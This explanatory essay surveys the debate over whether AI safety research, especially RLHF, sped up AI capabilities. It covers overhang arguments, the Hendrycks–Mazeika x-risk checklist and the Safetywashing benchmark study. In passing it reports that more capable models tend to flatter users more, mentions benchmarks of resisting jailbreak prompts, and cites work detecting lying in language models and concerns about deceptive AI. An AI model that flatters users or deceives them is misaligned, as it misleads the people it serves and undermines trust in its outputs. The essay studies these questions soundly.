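Here capabilities would reach infinity at a definite date, and multiplying C by 1.01 shortens the remaining time by about 1%. That is ten weeks if the date is 20 years away but only one week if it is two years away, so an early push does matter more than a late one. Something like this could happen if AI increasingly does the research that improves AI, so Conjecture may have been right about the danger of early gains even though its graph did not support that claim.

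It also argued that small contributions add up if every safety researcher assumes their own makes no difference. In another discussion, Christiano estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even if that tenth worked directly on capabilities, he expected a speedup of only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much depends on computing power. On these figures the total effect is still small, though a 1% speedup over 20 years comes to about ten weeks.

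Conjecture wanted the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming before anyone acted on it, because people can gain money and prestige by finding such a case persuasive. Shah had not felt those incentives at DeepMind or at his previous research centre. He thought safety researchers were more affected by discomfort at making the problem worse and by friends who disapproved of capabilities work. Both kinds of pressure surely exist, but they don't help estimate how many weeks were lost because of RLHF.

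### Time lost now and regained later

Christiano's other defence was that some of the lost time would be regained later. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been slower until they realised their mistake, then faster and more sudden. The unused potential would have been an overhang, like the unused chips that worried people at OpenAI.

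Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. It argued that nobody can say which abilities are safe to draw out of a given model, so each advance is a gamble whose odds worsen as models improve. Shah did not see this as a rebuttal, since Christiano had already accepted that using up an overhang makes AI more capable sooner. For Shah, the question was how much slower progress would be afterwards.

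Christiano put numbers on it in the same thread. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI only half a year closer. The building of chip factories, the training of new researchers and the growth of budgets all take time, and a more impressive chatbot does not speed them up in proportion. Safety researchers therefore lose one year now but regain half a year later. He also thought that later time was worth more, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and the rest of the world would be paying attention. As a formula:

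net effect in present-day years = (share regained × value of later time) − 1

If acceleration loses one year, half of that time is regained later, and a later year is worth two present ones, the net effect is (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm. If a later year is worth three present ones, safety gains the equivalent of half a present year. If it is worth the same as a present one, safety loses half a year. Sensible people might accept values across this range, and the choice of value can change the conclusion from harmful to helpful.

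The share regained is especially uncertain. A researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary work on this in the thread. Technology might follow an underlying trend, so that an unusually large advance today would be a poor guide to where the technology will be in ten years. Or advances might arrive independently, so that a large one puts all later technology permanently ahead. In data on AI and other technologies, the group found no sign that large advances slowed later progress, which suggests that little of the lost time is regained. But the dataset was small, the statistics were not rigorous, and the researcher's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

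RLHF is easier to defend than most advances. Christiano argued that ideas like RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting need no long preparation, so a field that had missed them would catch up very quickly once it wanted to. If he is right, much of the lost time would be regained. One commenter replied that using up this overhang early is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly do so anyway, and if doing it early doesn't attract money or produce insights that keep progress ahead afterwards. ChatGPT didn't meet the second condition, because investors reacted to it at once.

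Christiano thought acceleration had probably been good for safety until about GPT-3 and bad since then. He suggested that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its early 2023 level by 2018 and then progressed more slowly, leaving more time to respond. Conjecture's staff agreed that there had been a turning point, but placed it at GPT-2. They also thought that large language models were a historical accident, and that researchers might have built something safer out of smaller, specialised systems if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling. On that view, an early advance influences which kind of AI people build, as well as bringing forward progress that would have happened anyway.

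By February 2023 both sides believed that faster progress was now harmful. They disagreed about whether it had also been harmful in the years when safety researchers developed RLHF. By Christiano's dates, most of that work took place when a little acceleration did no harm.

Altman drew a bolder conclusion from similar reasoning. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* quotes him arguing in February 2023 that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower final stage, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He later sought huge investments in chip manufacturing, which would add to the unused computing power he had treated as a danger. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the case for racing "a pretty bad argument", since nobody is close to solving alignment. Altman's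 use of the argument does not refute Christiano, who was defending a side effect of safety research, not a race. But it shows how easily a company can take an argument that the harm is smaller than it looks and use it as a reason to go faster.

### How much can safety researchers speed AI up?

Another comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* offered a general formula for the harm done by safety research, as a share of its benefit:

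harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, relative to how much they would if they tried. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, relative to the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month.

In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and A × B months of capabilities progress, and each month of capabilities progress counts C times as much as a month of safety progress. The commenter suggested 1% or 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, which makes the harm 1–10% of the benefit. He thought the true figure was nearer 1%, because better chips and experience with products also bring powerful AI closer. He thought avoiding every safety topic with a commercial side effect would do far more harm.

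He recognised that people who worry about acceleration would choose a much higher value for B.

| Accidental speed-up compared with trying (B) | Harm if A is 1% | Harm if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 1% of the benefit | 10% |
| As much | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |

Habryka's view of RLHF was close to the claim that people could speed up AI more by accident than on purpose. He thought the safety team had found an obstacle that people working on capabilities had overlooked.

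The same disagreement came up again in 2024, in a LessWrong discussion of whether safety researchers should publish less. One participant estimated that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up AI progress by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved the speed of their work, all of safety research would suffer, so secrecy seemed likely to do more harm than good.

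Someone replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, citing RLHF, which had let OpenAI turn "weird text predictors" into a generally useful product. The first participant doubted that this was the usual pattern, because safety research would then have to be better at producing profit and capabilities than research aimed at them. A third person complained that such arguments replace what we know about a case with abstract multipliers.

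That complaint is fair. Head counts reflect what a typical safety project does, but they can miss the effect of an exceptional one, such as RLHF, in a field with hundreds of harmless projects. If 10,000 people were responsible for AI progress between 2017 and 2020, the average person accounted for 0.01% of it. Christiano's estimate of his own share, a few tenths of a percent, is 20 to 50 times that average, although he was not trying to speed up progress.

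Christiano's estimate, however, covers both early language models and human feedback, and he thought the models were the larger part of the problem. He told Habryka that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". The sceptic of 2024 agreed that people who cared about safety had plausibly brought powerful AI substantially closer, and thought they had done so by working on capabilities directly. Christiano said a few people could have had such an effect because AI researchers persistently preferred clever ideas to paying for bigger models, and OpenAI corrected that mistake earlier than others would have when it trained GPT-3.

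## Attempts to measure safety gains against capability gains

The estimates of time lost were guesses made after ChatGPT came out, and MIRI's secrecy did not help anyone else judge their own research. Several months before ChatGPT, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offered researchers a way to check their work for capabilities externalities. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika shared the worry that safety work could hasten the danger, but they rejected the theory camp's remedy. They thought abstract research on perfectly safe AI had made little headway, partly because it had no experiments to weed out bad ideas.

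### Comparing the two gains

A more capable AI system may have fewer accidents, but it can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Raising a safety score by making the whole system more capable therefore does not clearly reduce the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure both how much a method improves a particular kind of safety and how much it changes a standard measure of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A good method improves the balance between safety and general ability. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

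In a hypothetical example, a chatbot avoids giving dangerous medical advice in 60% of test cases and scores 50% on a general exam. One team adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and another trains the chatbot on more textbooks. Both changes raise the safety score to 70%, but the textbooks also raise the exam score to 58%. Among ordinary chatbots in this example, each extra point on the exam comes with one extra point of safety.

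| Version | Exam score | Safety score | Safety expected from exam score | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| With filter | 50 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| With textbooks | 58 | 70 | 68 | 2 |

By this standard the filter is much better safety research, because most of the benefit from the textbooks would have come with the next general improvement anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika spoke loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio works badly, since the filter's would be 10 divided by zero. A ratio also can't show how much safety makes up for a given gain in capabilities, because that depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

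The more cautious advice comes closer to meeting Soares's objection that a project can advance alignment more than capabilities and still shorten the time available for slower research that needs it. A method that adds nothing to general ability shortens that time little, unless it attracts investment for some other reason.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that two popular safety goals were likely to bring capability gains. One was modelling what users prefer. People prefer smarter assistants, so training on their preferences about summaries, answers and code can make a model more capable in general. Later results on RLHF support this warning when capability is measured by usefulness to customers, but hardly at all when it is measured by exam scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

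The other goal was truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and an honest one asserts only what it believes. They advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, since accuracy is already a central aim of ordinary AI research.

They also rejected the main arguments for scaling models for safety's sake. Researchers who said they needed stronger systems to study could, they argued, work on the many neglected problems in existing ones and wait for the rest of the field to supply better models. They opposed racing ahead to build powerful AI responsibly because they thought it "highly dubious" that any group could reliably keep a large lead.

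### Filling in the checklist

The paper ends with a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can attach to their work. They have to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and then name a way it could hasten the danger. They also tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. Researchers would have to tick that box for most work on RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that no single answer decides whether a project is worthwhile.

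Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled it in for *The Expertise Problem*, a study of RLHF with several human teachers who know about different things. In simulations, a system learned much better when it could put each question to the teacher who knew most about it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote that the gains from learning human preferences "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk". Though they said they were uncertain, they still expected such work to do more good than harm, because it helps AI's performance on tasks that are hard to score, including alignment research itself, keep up with its performance on tasks that are easy to score. Amodei made a similar argument in 2017.

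In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) replaced the reinforcement learning in RLHF with a simpler procedure in which the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on it. On the checklist, they reported no significant change in capabilities and a significant improvement in safety. Their model scored 34.5% on a broad test of knowledge, against 34.4% for Alpaca, an existing model of similar size. It did better than Alpaca on some tests of ethics and worse on others, so the safety results were more mixed than the checklist answer suggests.

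When asked about possible harm, they answered that RLHF was hard to implement, which had perhaps kept it within large laboratories. An easier method, they said, might make chatbots more usable, create more hype and speed up investment. A knowledge test cannot detect these effects, but they are how ChatGPT is supposed to have brought powerful AI closer.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found patterns of activity in language models that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and used them to detect lying or change how a model behaves. They said this did not broadly improve capabilities, because they only nudged the behaviour of a fixed model. But they could imagine harm if people became less worried about deceptive AI and companies or countries then raced harder.

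These answers show that the authors had thought about acceleration, and they give readers specific claims to test. They are weak evidence that the work was harmless, because researchers have an interest in a favourable answer and nobody else has to agree with their judgement of what is minor. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves filled in a sheet for a paper they had helped write on moral behaviour in text games. They disclosed that the team had made GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, but left the box for general goals empty because similar tools already existed. That is probably fair, but it relies on the researchers' own judgement of their work's counterfactual effect.

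### Safetywashing

Two years later, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), Hendrycks and others tested safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measured general ability. The title refers to presenting general capability gains as progress on safety.

They began by building a general capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each benchmark, they rescaled the models' results to have the same average and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

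capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight from the analysis. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

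| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
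| Resisting prompts written to defeat its safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities, so a company could improve them simply by training a larger model. Some other benchmarks had negative correlations, because more capable models tended to flatter users more and to score higher on tests of weapons knowledge.

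The way researchers measure a property can change the result completely. Calibration had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy when Ren and colleagues used the Brier score, but only 20.1% when they used a measure called RMS calibration error. The Brier score adds a term that depends on how often the model is right:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right 50% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

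#### What a correlation leaves open

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) compared finished models and found that the safety benchmarks most closely correlated with general ability were about as closely correlated with the computing power used in training. Companies that spent more on training got models that did better on both these benchmarks and tests of general ability. The study doesn't show that safety research made AI more capable, because the same correlations could have appeared if safety researchers had contributed nothing to capabilities.

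The correlations between safety and capability scores fit better with general progress raising safety scores than with safety research raising capabilities. This supports the complaint that safety researchers may be wasting effort on problems that larger models will solve anyway. It would support the complaint about acceleration only if safety money and staff then went into ordinary capabilities research under another name. Ren and colleagues thought this happened, and blamed public relations, grant applications and the habit of counting anything from a safety team as safety research, but they did not measure how often it happened.

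To find out what a method does, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it. For example, scores on human-preference benchmarks closely track general ability across models, but OpenAI found that RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points by using what models already represented internally. Their method isn't equivalent to a larger model just because a larger model would also have scored higher.

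A low correlation with general ability also does not prove that safety research is harmless. Resistance to hostile prompts does not rise with general ability, but a company may judge a chatbot fit to release because of it.

### Later checks

Individual correlations should be interpreted with care. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 76% with a test of general knowledge, but the proportion of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 16%. That second figure had been 85% when only nine models had been tested.

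They also thought at first that models good at recognising harmless records were worse at refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −64% with seven models but 2% with 18. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is enough to trust their highest figures. But with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in 20, so the figures for bias and for resisting hostile prompts are much less certain.

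It is also doubtful that safety can be measured on a single scale. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports that those meant to test the same capability rank models in a similar order, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety often do not. This may be because safety has many parts. Whether a method appears to improve the balance between safety and capability can therefore depend on which benchmark is used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a safety benchmark involves a judgement about harm. For example, GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it could help someone design a weapon.

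*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, is more encouraging. It describes capability and safety as only partly correlated, and reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than greater general ability alone would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted this kind of progress.

None of these comparisons tracks whether an idea from a safety team ended up in someone else's product. One way to do that would be to count how often papers on improving AI performance cite the 2017 paper on human preferences, and compare this with other machine-learning papers of the same age. A high count would show that the idea had spread, but not that its users could not have made progress without it. Citation counts would also miss anything companies use but never publish.

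### Would developers use harmless methods?

Strictly following the advice to avoid capability gains could leave safety researchers with methods that nobody adopts. One example of this risk is adversarial training, in which researchers attack a network while it learns to make it harder to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika note in their own checklist for the method that it makes training more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and that most image classifiers in real use do without it. InstructGPT, by contrast, was adopted because customers liked it.

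The checklist accounts for this with a question about whether a method sacrifices capabilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought companies under competitive pressure would probably avoid a method that did, unless regulation forced them to use it. They answer the objection by arguing that a safety method has to sacrifice little, but does not have to be profitable. Researchers can work on reducing the sacrifice and have the method ready when an accident or a new law makes companies want it. Plenty of people already work on methods that improve products.

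This answer works well for filters, monitors and other additions to a finished system, although even these can have commercial effects. The medical filter in the example leaves the exam score unchanged, but a hospital might buy the chatbot only because it has the filter. The answer is weaker for alignment, because a system that reliably does what people intend is safer and more useful for the same reason. A strict rule against useful side effects would exclude alignment research no matter how much that research reduced the risk.
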